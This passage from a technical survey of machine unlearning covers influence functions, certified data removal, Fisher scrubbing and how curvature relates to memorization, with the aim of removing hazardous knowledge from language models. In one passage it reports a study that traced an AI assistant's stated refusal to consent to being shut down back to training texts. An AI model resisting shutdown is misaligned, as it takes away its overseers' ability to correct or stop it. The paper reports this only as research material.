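The response per unit of ε, −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), is the influence of z on the weights. Dropping z from the training set means setting ε = −1/n, so the removal step is

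θ without z ≈ θ̂ + (1/n) H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

The gradient points in the direction that raises the loss on z fastest. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ divides it by the curvature in each direction, so the step goes further along flatter directions. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples. The weights move far only in directions where moving them barely raises the loss on those examples. The dot product of the removal step and the loss gradient on a test example estimates how much the loss on that example would change without z.

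The derivation assumes that training has converged to a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex. A strictly convex loss curves upward in every direction, so there is only one minimum and H has an inverse. Regularized logistic regression meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't, because developers often stop training early and many sets of weights can fit the data equally well.

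### Measuring curvature on the data that remain

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, and its loss on a number z is ½(θ − z)². Training on 1, 2, 3 and 10 sets θ to their mean, 4. The curvature is 1, and the gradient on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. To remove 10, the influence formula changes θ by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5, which gives 2.5. Retraining without 10 would give 2, the mean of the remaining numbers.

The error comes from the dropped term, since this loss is exactly quadratic and the quadratic approximation introduces no error. With the 10 removed, only three of the four examples contribute to the curvature, which is ¾ on the same scale. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives −2, which moves the weight to exactly 2. This is a Newton step, which moves to the minimum of a quadratic approximation to the loss, in this case the loss on the remaining data.

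When the forget set is one example in a million, the two steps are usually almost the same, but they can still differ greatly along directions that few other examples use. If the forget set supplies 90% of the curvature in some direction, the full-data curvature is ten times that of the remaining data, and the influence step covers only a tenth of the distance. An unlearning method most needs to change these directions. It should therefore measure curvature on the data whose behavior it is meant to preserve, since curvature measured on all the data also protects the forget set.

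If the Hessian is computed only on the retained data, the curvature is zero in any direction that only the forget set uses, and the length of the step in that direction depends entirely on damping. Goel and Sridhar (2025), in *Delete and Retain*, use the full-data Hessian for this reason and say that it is more stable in practice. They remove a whole topic from linear document classifiers in one step and report accuracy on the other topics close to that of retraining. This is weak evidence that the step works, because they also switch off the deleted topic's output. Their printed formula also subtracts the step, whereas their derivation implies that it should be added.

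### Tests of the estimate

Koh and Liang solve Hs = ∇ℓ(z_test) without building the Hessian H. They repeatedly multiply H by vectors, and each multiplication takes about as much compute as a gradient. The same s can be used for every training example, because each example's influence is a dot product between s and that example's gradient.

In "Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions", Koh and Liang tested their influence estimates on a logistic regression model trained on 55,000 handwritten digits. They chose a test image that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on it, and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes. They then tested a neural network with 2,616 weights that had not been trained to convergence, adding damping to make the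 Hessian invertible. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

Another of their experiments resembles tracing a bad behavior to its source. They trained a model on about 20,000 hospital patients to predict who would be readmitted, after removing all but four of the children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misclassified many children. The cause was hard to find from the weights, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. Influence scores made it obvious, because each of the four children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

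Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of removing larger groups of training examples. This matters for hazardous knowledge, which may be spread over thousands of documents. Removing many examples moves the weights further, and Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the first-order estimate can then be inaccurate. Adding second-order terms brought the estimate closer to the true effect in linear models.

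### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, turned the Newton step into a method with a guarantee. Training and removal both involve some randomness, so each produces a range of possible models. For any set T of possible models, the guarantee requires

e^(−τ) ≤ P(edited model is in T) / P(model trained without x is in T) ≤ e^τ

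where x is the removed example and τ is a tolerance chosen in advance. At τ = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%. An attacker who can inspect every weight therefore learns very little about whether x was ever in the training data.

Even weights close to the retrained ones can reveal what was removed. Guo and colleagues describe a linear model in which one weight is nonzero only if a particular example was in the training set, so shrinking that weight almost to zero would still show that the example was used. They therefore add a random linear term to the loss before training, which hides the small error left by the Newton step. For least-squares regression the step is exact, as with the mean above, and needs no noise. For logistic regression, they calculate an upper bound on the error of each removal, keep a running total, and retrain from scratch when the total exceeds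 a set limit.

Guo and colleagues classified photographs of scenes with a linear model that used features from a network trained on public images. Accepting a drop in accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3% allowed them to make more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds to retrain the linear model. In a test on handwritten digits, removing oddly shaped digits required the largest changes to the weights. They suggest that models memorize the details of such outliers, which makes their effect harder to undo.

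The guarantee does not cover non-convex losses, so it can't certify removal from a whole neural network trained in the ordinary way. In the photograph test, it covers only the final linear layer and assumes that the layers below it were not trained on the private data.

Even a perfect certificate would guarantee only that the influence of specific training data was removed, which may leave the knowledge in that data intact. If a thousand other documents describe the same laboratory protocol as the removed one, a model trained without that document can still describe the protocol, and so can the certified model. Certified removal would eliminate hazardous knowledge only if the forget set included everything the model could have learned it from.

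*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a later version of the method that takes one Newton step on the remaining data and then adds Gaussian noise directly to the weights. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one step is enough in low dimensions but can be too few in high ones. Under its definition and assumptions, good accuracy requires at least two steps even to remove a single example.

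### Fisher scrubbing

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, pursued a similar goal for neural networks: nothing that an attacker computes from the weights should reveal the forget set. They also began with a Newton step that uses the curvature of the retained data, followed by noise to cover its errors. For a deep network they replaced the Hessian with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. This proved too crude for the Newton step, so they dropped the step and kept only the noise:

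new weight = old weight + c × F^(−1/4) × random Gaussian number

Here F is the weight's Fisher value on the retained data, and c sets the overall amount of noise. A weight with 10,000 times less curvature than another receives ten times as much noise.

This formula does not include the forget set. Fisher scrubbing damages the weights that matter least for performance on the retained data, whether or not they store anything about the forget set. It uses curvature to limit collateral damage and has no separate step for locating the target.

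Golatkar and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers. The table shows error rates in percent. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Forget set | Tested on | Original | Retrained | Fisher scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 images from one CIFAR-10 class | Forget set | 0.0 | 19.3 | 23.3 |
| | Retained data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| | New images | 14.4 | 14.6 | 19.8 |
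| A whole CIFAR-10 class | Forget set | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| | Retained data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| | New images | 14.4 | 21.1 | 23.7 |
| 100 photographs of one celebrity | Forget set | 0.0 | 15.3 | 8.0 |
| | Retained data | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| | New images | 10.2 | 10.3 | 14.5 |

Scrubbing brings error on the forget set closer to that of the retrained network, but it also causes errors on data the network should have kept. Scrubbing 100 images lowered accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images by about five percentage points, while retraining without them barely lowered it.

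Golatkar and colleagues also ran a relearning attack, counting how many passes over the forget set each edited network needed to relearn it. Gradient ascent on the forget set raised error on an entire class to 100%, as retraining does, but the network then relearned the class very quickly. Scrubbed networks took longer, closer to the time needed by a network that had never seen the data. This suggests that scrubbing removes more than gradient ascent does. But the comparison did not include a network with the same amount of noise spread evenly over its weights, so it can't show whether the curvature mattered.

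A follow-up, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), found that Fisher scrubbing could forget as much as a newer method only by causing high error on retained and new data. It also warned that scrubbing may make the forgotten examples more noticeable to an attacker. In Foster and colleagues' rocket experiment, a Fisher-based method also harmed performance, leaving a classifier with 1% accuracy.

Curvature-shaped noise has stronger theoretical support in simpler models. In *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning*, Doikov and Koloskova (2026) take repeated Newton steps on the retained data, then add more noise in directions where the loss on those data has less curvature. They prove a certified unlearning guarantee for linear models such as logistic regression, and show that the Newton steps have a better convergence guarantee than gradient descent. They also prove that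 the weights need to move only a short distance if a model trained without the forget set would still predict that set well. In that case, the retained data already contain much of the same information, so removal is easiest when it takes away the least knowledge.

### Do influence estimates predict retraining?

In larger networks, influence estimates often fail to match retraining as closely as they did in Koh and Liang's experiments. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, first trained networks on a dataset of flower measurements, keeping them small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They compared the estimated ranking of training examples with the ranking from retraining, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation was 0.97 for a network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.508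 for one trained without it. Widening a network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower in deeper networks, whose loss was more sharply curved. On ImageNet, the retraining results were themselves too noisy to be a reliable standard for comparison.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, replied that most of the mismatch is not an error in the estimates. They split it into five parts:

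1. Retraining usually starts from new random weights, while the estimate starts from the trained ones. A network has many good solutions, so the two can end up in different places.
2. Damping keeps the estimate close to the trained weights.
3. If training stopped early, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. The estimate assumes that the weights respond linearly.
5. The solver finds H⁻¹∇ℓ only approximately.

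In their experiments, the first three parts accounted for most of the mismatch, and the linear approximation and solver error were at least ten times smaller in most networks. They concluded that the estimates answer a different question accurately. The quantity is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the weights θ that minimize

average change in outputs on the training data + εℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

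where θₛ is the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum, and λ is the damping constant. A Bregman divergence measures the change in outputs, and for the usual language-model loss it equals the KL divergence from the old predictions to the new ones. To remove an example, ε is negative. The PBRF then describes a model that does worse on z but otherwise keeps its outputs and weights close to what they were. Its response to a small ε is −(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ(z), where G is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and I is the identity matrix.

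This reply does not fully explain the flower experiments. Basu and colleagues trained those networks to convergence and started retraining from the trained weights, which rules out the first and third parts. They blamed the linear approximation, which Bae and colleagues found to be a minor factor in other settings. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the earlier experiments and questioned how researchers validate influence functions.

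Recent work has mostly adopted the PBRF as the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the original form performs poorly in practice and presents the PBRF as a remedy. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the classical formula is undefined for networks with singular Hessians, while the damped Gauss-Newton formula gives the exact influence under the PBRF. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which studies the influence of groups of examples, evaluates its estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining.

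A close match with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) supports using the influence-function step as an edit, because the PBRF raises the loss on a target while keeping other behavior the same. The match doesn't show that the edited network resembles one that never saw the data, so it doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. McKinney and colleagues apply the same step to hazardous text.

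### Influence in a 52-billion-parameter model

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae, Cem Anil and colleagues scaled the method up to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Older solvers need up to thousands of steps for each output studied. With EK-FAC, the researchers fit the curvature once and then needed only a few matrix multiplications per output. Computing a gradient for every candidate training sequence also took a lot of computation. They reduced this by using each gradient for dozens of outputs, or by first selecting sequences that shared words with the output.

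EK-FAC's estimates matched the PBRF about as well as those from an older iterative solver, both on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model. Both methods did better than a plain dot product between gradients, which leaves curvature out. The sequences that EK-FAC ranked highest clearly overlapped with the model's output, while those that the dot product ranked highest had no noticeable connection to it. This is good evidence that curvature helps to find relevant documents, but not that it can find the weights where the model stores what it learned from them.

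Influence was spread unevenly over many sequences. The highest scores followed a power law, meaning that a few sequences scored far above the rest but the scores fell off gradually. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the output. Grosse and colleagues call this measure crude because it ignores sequences with negative influence, and they suspect it understates how concentrated influence is.

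Individual training sequences had small effects. An influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence to the training data would multiply the probability of the model's output by about 2.7. Across the eight outputs examined in the 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence had an influence above 1, and few had an influence above 0.1.

Smaller models showed the same power-law pattern, but the kind of document ranked highest changed with model size. In one test, the output was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with this output, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel about Hal, a lonely computer on a spaceship, and another described a man struggling to survive in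 a desert. Texts in other languages also had more influence on larger models.

Famous quotations were the exception. For six outputs that repeated well-known passages, the top 100 sequences all contained nearly identical text. But the top match for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* had an influence of only 0.009, so another copy would raise the line's probability by less than 1%. The line probably appears so often in the training data that no single copy matters much.

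The researchers also measured how much invented training sequences influenced invented facts. A sequence had influence if it mentioned the subject before the answer, even when reworded, but almost none if the answer came first. On average, influence was spread about evenly across the network's layers, although the middle layers produced the most abstract matches.

Their analysis covered only pretrained models and left out the attention layers. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC influence to models trained in several stages, such as pretraining followed by fine-tuning. In a small language model, the method's accuracy score was 0.612 with the attention layers and 0.523 without them. The attention layers held 25% of the weights under study but contributed only 14.5% of the influence.

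### Tracing a dangerous ability to its sources

A developer could use these tools to search for the training documents from which a model learned something hazardous, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The search might well find the source if the model were reciting a rare text, as it did with the famous quotations, but if the knowledge came from many sources, there might be no small set of documents to remove.

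In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000 sequences. If the ability behaved like the outputs that Grosse and colleagues studied, removing all of these would still leave between 48% and 88% of the positive influence. This range is only a rough guide because it comes from adding up estimates for single documents, and such sums become less reliable for large groups.

A longer list would also contain more material worth keeping. In a large model, the influential documents may share only a theme with the dangerous topic, so they could include ordinary papers on vaccines or animal disease. Grosse and colleagues did not test whether an ability disappears when the highest-ranked sequences are removed and the model is retrained. Their results make it doubtful that removing a short list of documents would be enough, but they can't rule it out for a particular ability.

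For hazardous knowledge, developers therefore usually use stand-in texts. The removal step can still use the gradient on these texts, but the step no longer approximates retraining without a known part of the training data.

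## Curvature around individual memorized examples

A developer who can't list the documents behind a dangerous ability could still try to recognize memorized content from the loss. Several studies find that a network's loss is unusually sharp around examples it has memorized. Using this to edit a network is harder, because sharpness around one example can disappear when averaged over many, and memorized content may not be stored in any particular part of the weights.

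### Sharp loss around single images

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured how sharply an image classifier's loss curves around each training image. They shifted every pixel up or down at random by a tiny amount and squared the size of the resulting change in the loss gradient. Up to a constant factor, the average over ten random shifts estimates the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian with respect to the image's pixels, with the weights held fixed. This input curvature differs from the weight curvature that pruning and influence functions use.

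The images with the lowest input curvature were typical members of their class, and those with the highest were unusual, ambiguous or mislabeled. Garg and colleagues compared their results with memorization scores that Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang had calculated by training thousands of networks. An image's score is

P(correct label, if trained with the image) − P(correct label, if trained without it)

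where "correct" means the label in the training data, even if that label is wrong. The cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.82 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 0.72 on ImageNet. Among the most memorized images it was 0.90 and 0.87. These figures are hard to interpret by themselves, because two lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity without being related.

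A test is easier to interpret when the errors are planted. Garg and colleagues gave some training images wrong labels, trained a network to fit them, and ranked all the images by curvature. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a mislabeled image ranked above a correctly labeled one. Random ranking would score 50. Confident Learning is an established method for finding label errors.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Low confidence | Confident Learning | Input curvature |
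|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 99.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| | 10% | 96.1 | 98.9 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 84.2 | 92.4 | 97.4 |
| | 10% | 81.5 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 85.0 | 83.1 | 90.9 |
| | 10% | 83.4 | 84.6 | 84.3 |

Curvature was best at finding errors when they were rare. It also helped find errors that nobody had added deliberately. Of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature, 45 belonged to duplicate pairs with conflicting labels.

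On CIFAR-100, input curvature rose early in training and fell once the network began to overfit. By then the network already classified the training images correctly, and further training mainly raised its confidence, which flattens the loss. With two classes, the curvature with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the labeled class. This is 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999. Garg and colleagues therefore averaged curvature over all of training, which is impossible with only the finished model. The most memorized images still had higher curvature than the average training image at every stage.

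Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason. Under several assumptions about training, they prove that

|memorization score of z| ≤ (1/L) × average input curvature at z + c

L is the largest possible loss, the average is over networks trained without z, and c is the same for every example. A memorization score can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if c is below 1. One term in c is about 4m/L times the gap between training loss and expected loss on new data, where m is the number of training examples. With 50,000 training images, this term alone exceeds 1 unless the gap is smaller than L/200,000. For realistic networks, the bound probably allows any score, so the evidence linking curvature to memorization comes from experiments.

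Ravikumar and colleagues ran their experiments on 1,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and 100 trained on ImageNet. They sorted images into 50 groups by memorization score and plotted each group's average score against its highest curvature. The points fell close to a straight line, except at the extremes. Plotting only the highest curvature hides the variation within each group, so we can't judge from the line how well curvature predicts the memorization of a single image.

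### Results from image generators

Recent work suggests that curvature can be a poor predictor of memorization for single images in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 128 to 4,096 ImageNet images and two on photographs of faces. Average input curvature on the training images rose as the models began to reproduce them. Curvature on held-out images diverged from curvature on training images at about the point where copying accelerated, while the loss on held-out images was still falling. But once a model was copying heavily, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model would copy it.

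High curvature can also have causes other than memorization. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) measures the curvature of the model's log-probability at each pixel of a generated image. If the prompt asks for a black background, the background pixels can hardly vary, so their curvature is high even though the model has copied nothing. As with selective dampening, a comparison is more informative than the raw value, so Kim and Lee subtract the curvature of a model that fits the data less closely, either the same model without the prompt or an earlier version from training. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, this difference located copied regions better than an earlier method based on attention.

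### From inputs to weights

Input curvature and weight curvature are related. Suppose that a network's first layer computes s = Wx from an image x, and let H_s be the Hessian of the loss with respect to s. By the chain rule,

Hessian with respect to x = WᵀH_sW

Hessian with respect to W = H_s ⊗ xxᵀ

Input curvature and weight curvature both contain H_s, so an example that is sharp in one will often be sharp in the other. But input curvature also depends on how strongly W responds to each pixel. It gives one score per image, while an edit needs a score for each direction in the weights, so it can suggest which images a classifier has memorized but not what to change in the weights.

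Merullo and colleagues cite both classifier studies as evidence that memorized examples have sharp loss. They then switch to weight curvature averaged over a large dataset, where a direction that only one example uses looks flat. For example, if one memorized passage in a dataset of 10,000 examples has a squared gradient of 100 in a direction that no other example uses, the average curvature there is 100/10,000, or 0.01, compared with 1 for a direction in which every example has a squared gradient of 1.

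Gradients from different examples can cancel when averaged, and in practice they do, but the Fisher matrix averages squared gradients, which can't cancel. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on data with 10% wrong labels and found that the average gradients from correctly and wrongly labeled images pointed in nearly opposite directions. Their sum was much smaller than either one, but both groups would still contribute to the Fisher matrix.

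Suppose 200 of the 10,000 examples concern a hazardous topic, and all 200 use the same direction, each with a squared gradient of 100. The average squared gradient along that direction is 200 × 100/10,000 = 2, which is higher than the average for the shared direction.

| Direction | Examples using it | Squared gradient on each | Average curvature | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One memorized passage | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
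| Shared skill | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hazardous topic | 200 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 |

An edit that removed the flattest directions would delete the passage, even if it were a harmless poem, and keep the hazardous topic. A direction's place in the spectrum depends on how many examples use it and how strongly, not on whether the content is dangerous.

The 200 documents' gradients may share a direction only partly. If they were all at right angles to each other, each one's direction would average 0.01. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the sharpest combined direction would average 0.01 × (1 + 199 × 0.5), or about 1.0, the same as the shared skill. Hazardous knowledge could therefore fall almost anywhere in the spectrum, depending on how much its sources have in common.

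The last column of the table uses a measure from Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*. If example i contributes cᵢ to the curvature along a direction, the participation ratio for n examples is

(Σcᵢ)² / (n Σcᵢ²)

The measure of how evenly examples contribute to a direction's curvature is 1 when all n examples contribute equally and 1/n when only one contributes. Unlike average curvature alone, it separates the hazardous direction from the shared one. Someone would still have to check what the few contributing examples were about.

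### Testing dilution in small networks

Bernstein and colleagues tested the argument on networks small enough that they could compute the exact Fisher matrix for each layer. They added 500 randomly labeled images of random noise to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained a classifier to fit the whole set. They then kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay along its highest-curvature directions.

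In the first layer, 45 directions gave nearly full accuracy on the photographs but less than 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, adding directions back raised accuracy on both together, so no cutoff separated them. The participation ratios in the first layer matched the dilution argument, with photographs dominating the sharpest directions and noise images dominating the flattest.

The results were different when Bernstein and colleagues gave 10% of the ordinary photographs wrong labels. In the first layer, mislabeled and correctly labeled images contributed in the same proportion across the whole spectrum. Keeping only the sharpest directions still reduced memorization somewhat, but in a later layer the two groups separated clearly only when the Fisher matrix was computed on correctly labeled images alone. Hazardous biology probably resembles mislabeled photographs more than random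 noise, since it shares much of its vocabulary and reasoning with ordinary biology.

The sharpest directions for different memorized images also overlapped. Removing the nine sharpest directions for a single noise image reduced average accuracy on the noise images from 100% to 75.6%, while accuracy on new photographs fell only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The edit was selective for noise images as a group but much less selective for the targeted image. Bernstein and colleagues distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning because it cannot precisely delete chosen information.

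A simple linear model helps explain why removing flat directions can also remove useful knowledge. It has some informative features and many random ones, which identify individual examples and so let the model memorize wrong labels. Each random feature has a variance of 1. With one random feature for every four effective training examples, an informative feature needs a variance above 1 + √0.25, or 1.5, to be distinguishable from the noise. A feature with a variance of 1.3 is useful and stronger than any random feature, but it mixes with them in the measured directions, so deleting the flat directions removes part of it. If few labels are wrong, the model performs best when it keeps every direction.

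### Which memorized directions are easy to forget

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, study how overlap affects a common kind of unlearning, which lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. They treat the loss as quadratic near the trained weights and assume that each example's gradient is zero there. Consider one direction with curvature h_r on the retain set and h_f on the forget set. On average, each step multiplies the weights' distance from their trained values by

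1 − η(1 − α)h_r + ηαh_f

where η is the step size and α is the emphasis on forgetting. Let η = 0.1 and α = 0.3. If both curvatures are 1, the factor is 0.96, and after 100 steps less than 2% of a small displacement remains. If only the forget set uses the direction, the factor is 1.03 and the displacement grows 19-fold. The retain set holds shared directions in place and leaves the others free to move.

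Chang and Khanna's full analysis, called linear stability, adds the noise from training on small random batches. This noise can drive the weights away even where the average step pulls them back. They prove that the weights escape when curvature is high enough relative to coherence, which measures how closely the curvatures of different examples align. When each example curves in only one direction, their formula for a single dataset gives a coherence of 1 if those directions are all at right angles and a coherence equal to the number of examples if they coincide. Their text describes a value close to 1 as high alignment, but the formula implies the reverse. For unlearning, they apply the same idea to pairs of one retained and one forgotten example.

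They summarize the consequence as "the more you memorize, the easier you forget." A network that fits random details of its examples uses nearly unrelated directions for each one, so coherence is low. Their proof for a two-layer network compares upper bounds on coherence, which differ by at most a factor of two, so it supports the trend but doesn't establish it.

Chang and Khanna also trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of added noise, reasoning that more noise forces more memorization. They then unlearned 10% of the training set, called the forget set. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6, from least to most noise. The difference between the first two is well within the variation between runs. The third is far above 2.3, the loss from guessing evenly among ten classes, so the network had become confidently wrong about images it was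 supposed to forget. They did not test whether further training brings the content back.

Whether a network has resisted unlearning depends on the goal. In the selective dampening experiments, a network trained without the "sea" images still recognized most of them. An unlearned network that also recognizes them is therefore behaving correctly if the goal is to match a network trained without them, but unlearning has failed if the goal is to remove a dangerous ability. By this account, an isolated password would be easy to forget, while a method that draws on ordinary virology would be hard to forget. Chang and Khanna caution that verbatim memorization in language models may involve other mechanisms.

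### Does memorized content have a location?

Maini and colleagues found evidence against the long-standing view that the last few layers of a network do most of the memorizing. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it only on correctly labeled images, with the other layers frozen. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the wrong labels it had memorized, although the reset layer had been retrained without them, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them.

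Maini and colleagues then looked for individual neurons. For one image at a time, they switched off whichever unit most affected the network's output on that image with little effect on others, and repeated this until the prediction changed. On average, this took 5.1 units for a mislabeled image and 15.7 for a correctly labeled one, and the units were scattered over many layers. They conclude that a small set of neurons is responsible for memorization. But the counts don't distinguish this from another explanation, that memorized predictions are fragile, as the sharp loss around them suggests, and change when almost any well-chosen units are switched off.

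Developers can choose before training where a network will store memorized examples. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for individual training examples, activated them only when their example came up, and switched them all off after training. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the memorized wrong labels fell from 99.3% to 3.1%, and accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on training images presumed to be correctly labeled fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, but most of the newly misclassified images were ambiguous, unusual or actually mislabeled. This approach can't help with a model that has already finished training.

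*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) presents two tests of localization methods for language models. The first inserts new information into a small set of weights and checks whether a method finds those weights. The second deletes the neurons that a method selects and measures whether the model forgets a passage from its original training. According to *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), the methods could find neurons that contribute to memorization, but deleting them often affected other memorized passages too. This resembles what happened to the noise images in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

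In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They continued training Pythia, a family of open language models, on text with planted passages so they could control what each model memorized. Models needed a fair amount of repetition to memorize a passage, and later versions of a model, which were presumably better at language, memorized more readily. Models recited the passages using features spread throughout the network and their general language ability. Under stress tests, unlearning methods often failed to remove the passages and still made the model worse. Huang and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that particular weights store memorized text.

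Knowing where a model stores something may not show where best to edit it. Researchers often support a claim about location by changing that part of the model and checking that its behavior changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit. The paper examined causal tracing, which locates facts by measuring how much information about them each internal representation carries, and found that these locations did not predict which layer was best to edit. The same objection applies to curvature, because if an edit to flat directions suppresses a passage, an equally large edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

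Later studies have not settled whether memorization is localized. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, concludes that the evidence favors localization but finds no consensus on the details. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained language models to memorize wrong labels in 12 classification tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) studied attention in three Pythia models and found that the models could guess a significant share of the passages they seemed to have memorized, so there may be no stored copy of those passages to find. Merullo and colleagues consider memorization hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed, although they find directions related to recitation in some early and late layers. Bernstein and colleagues call it "both diffuse and localizable," because editing one layer can suppress it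 even though its traces extend across the network.

A method can also learn which weights to delete without first locating where the memorized text is stored. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* found that most earlier techniques, including those based on the work of Maini and Chang, traded speed against effectiveness. Its best method, Balanced Subnet, trains an on-off switch for individual weights to raise the loss on memorized text while keeping it low on other text. This requires examples of the memorized text, whereas an edit based on average curvature could in principle work without them.

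## An edit that deletes low-curvature directions from language models

To edit a language model, Merullo and colleagues measure curvature on a large sample of ordinary text, keep the parts of a weight matrix that lie along the sharpest directions, and delete the rest. If dilution makes the directions used to recite single passages look flat in a large language model too, deleting the flat directions should stop the model from reciting memorized text, including passages that nobody has identified.

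### How the edit works

The edit changes the multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks of a transformer, the standard design for language models. These blocks process each position in the text separately, unlike the attention layers. Each MLP block in the edited models has three weight matrices: gate, up and down. For a matrix W, the procedure is:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model. At each position, record the vector a that enters W and the gradient g of the loss with respect to W's output, with the next token sampled from the model's own predictions. Average the outer products to get K-FAC's two matrices, A from the inputs and G from the gradients.
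2. Find the eigenvectors uᵢ of G, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and the eigenvectors vⱼ of A, with eigenvalues μⱼ.
3. Rotate W into the curvature basis by computing Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ for every pair. This coefficient is the strength with which W turns an input along vⱼ into an output along uᵢ.
4. Rank the pairs by λᵢμⱼ, which is K-FAC's estimate of their curvature.
5. Keep pairs from the top of the ranking until their curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total. Set all other coefficients to zero.
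6. Rotate back. The new matrix is the sum of Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ over the pairs that remain.

Suppose that, for a 2×2 matrix, G has eigenvalues 2 and 0.05, and A has eigenvalues 4 and 0.1. Multiplying each eigenvalue of G by each eigenvalue of A gives 8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.005, which add up to 8.405. The top pair accounts for 95% of this total, so an edit set to keep at least 60% of the curvature keeps that pair and deletes the other three.

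Now suppose that both G and A have the eigenvectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and that W has rows (5, 1) and (2, 0). In the curvature basis, its coefficients are

C₁₁ = 4, C₁₂ = 3, C₂₁ = 2, C₂₂ = 1

The edit keeps only C₁₁. Rotating back gives a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), whose output depends only on the sum of the two inputs. The edit therefore removes any behavior that depended on their difference, regardless of its purpose.

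Before editing the model, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized text activates the flat directions more strongly than ordinary text does. They used OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights and public training data. At the input to the MLP block in layer 22, activations along the flattest half of the directions were 23% stronger on memorized text than on ordinary text. Along the sharpest tenth, they were 26% stronger on ordinary text. In the bands between, the difference shifted from memorized toward ordinary text as curvature increased. Ordinary text still activates the flat directions, only less strongly, so deleting them is bound to do some harm to the model's performance on ordinary text.

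### Balanced Subnet

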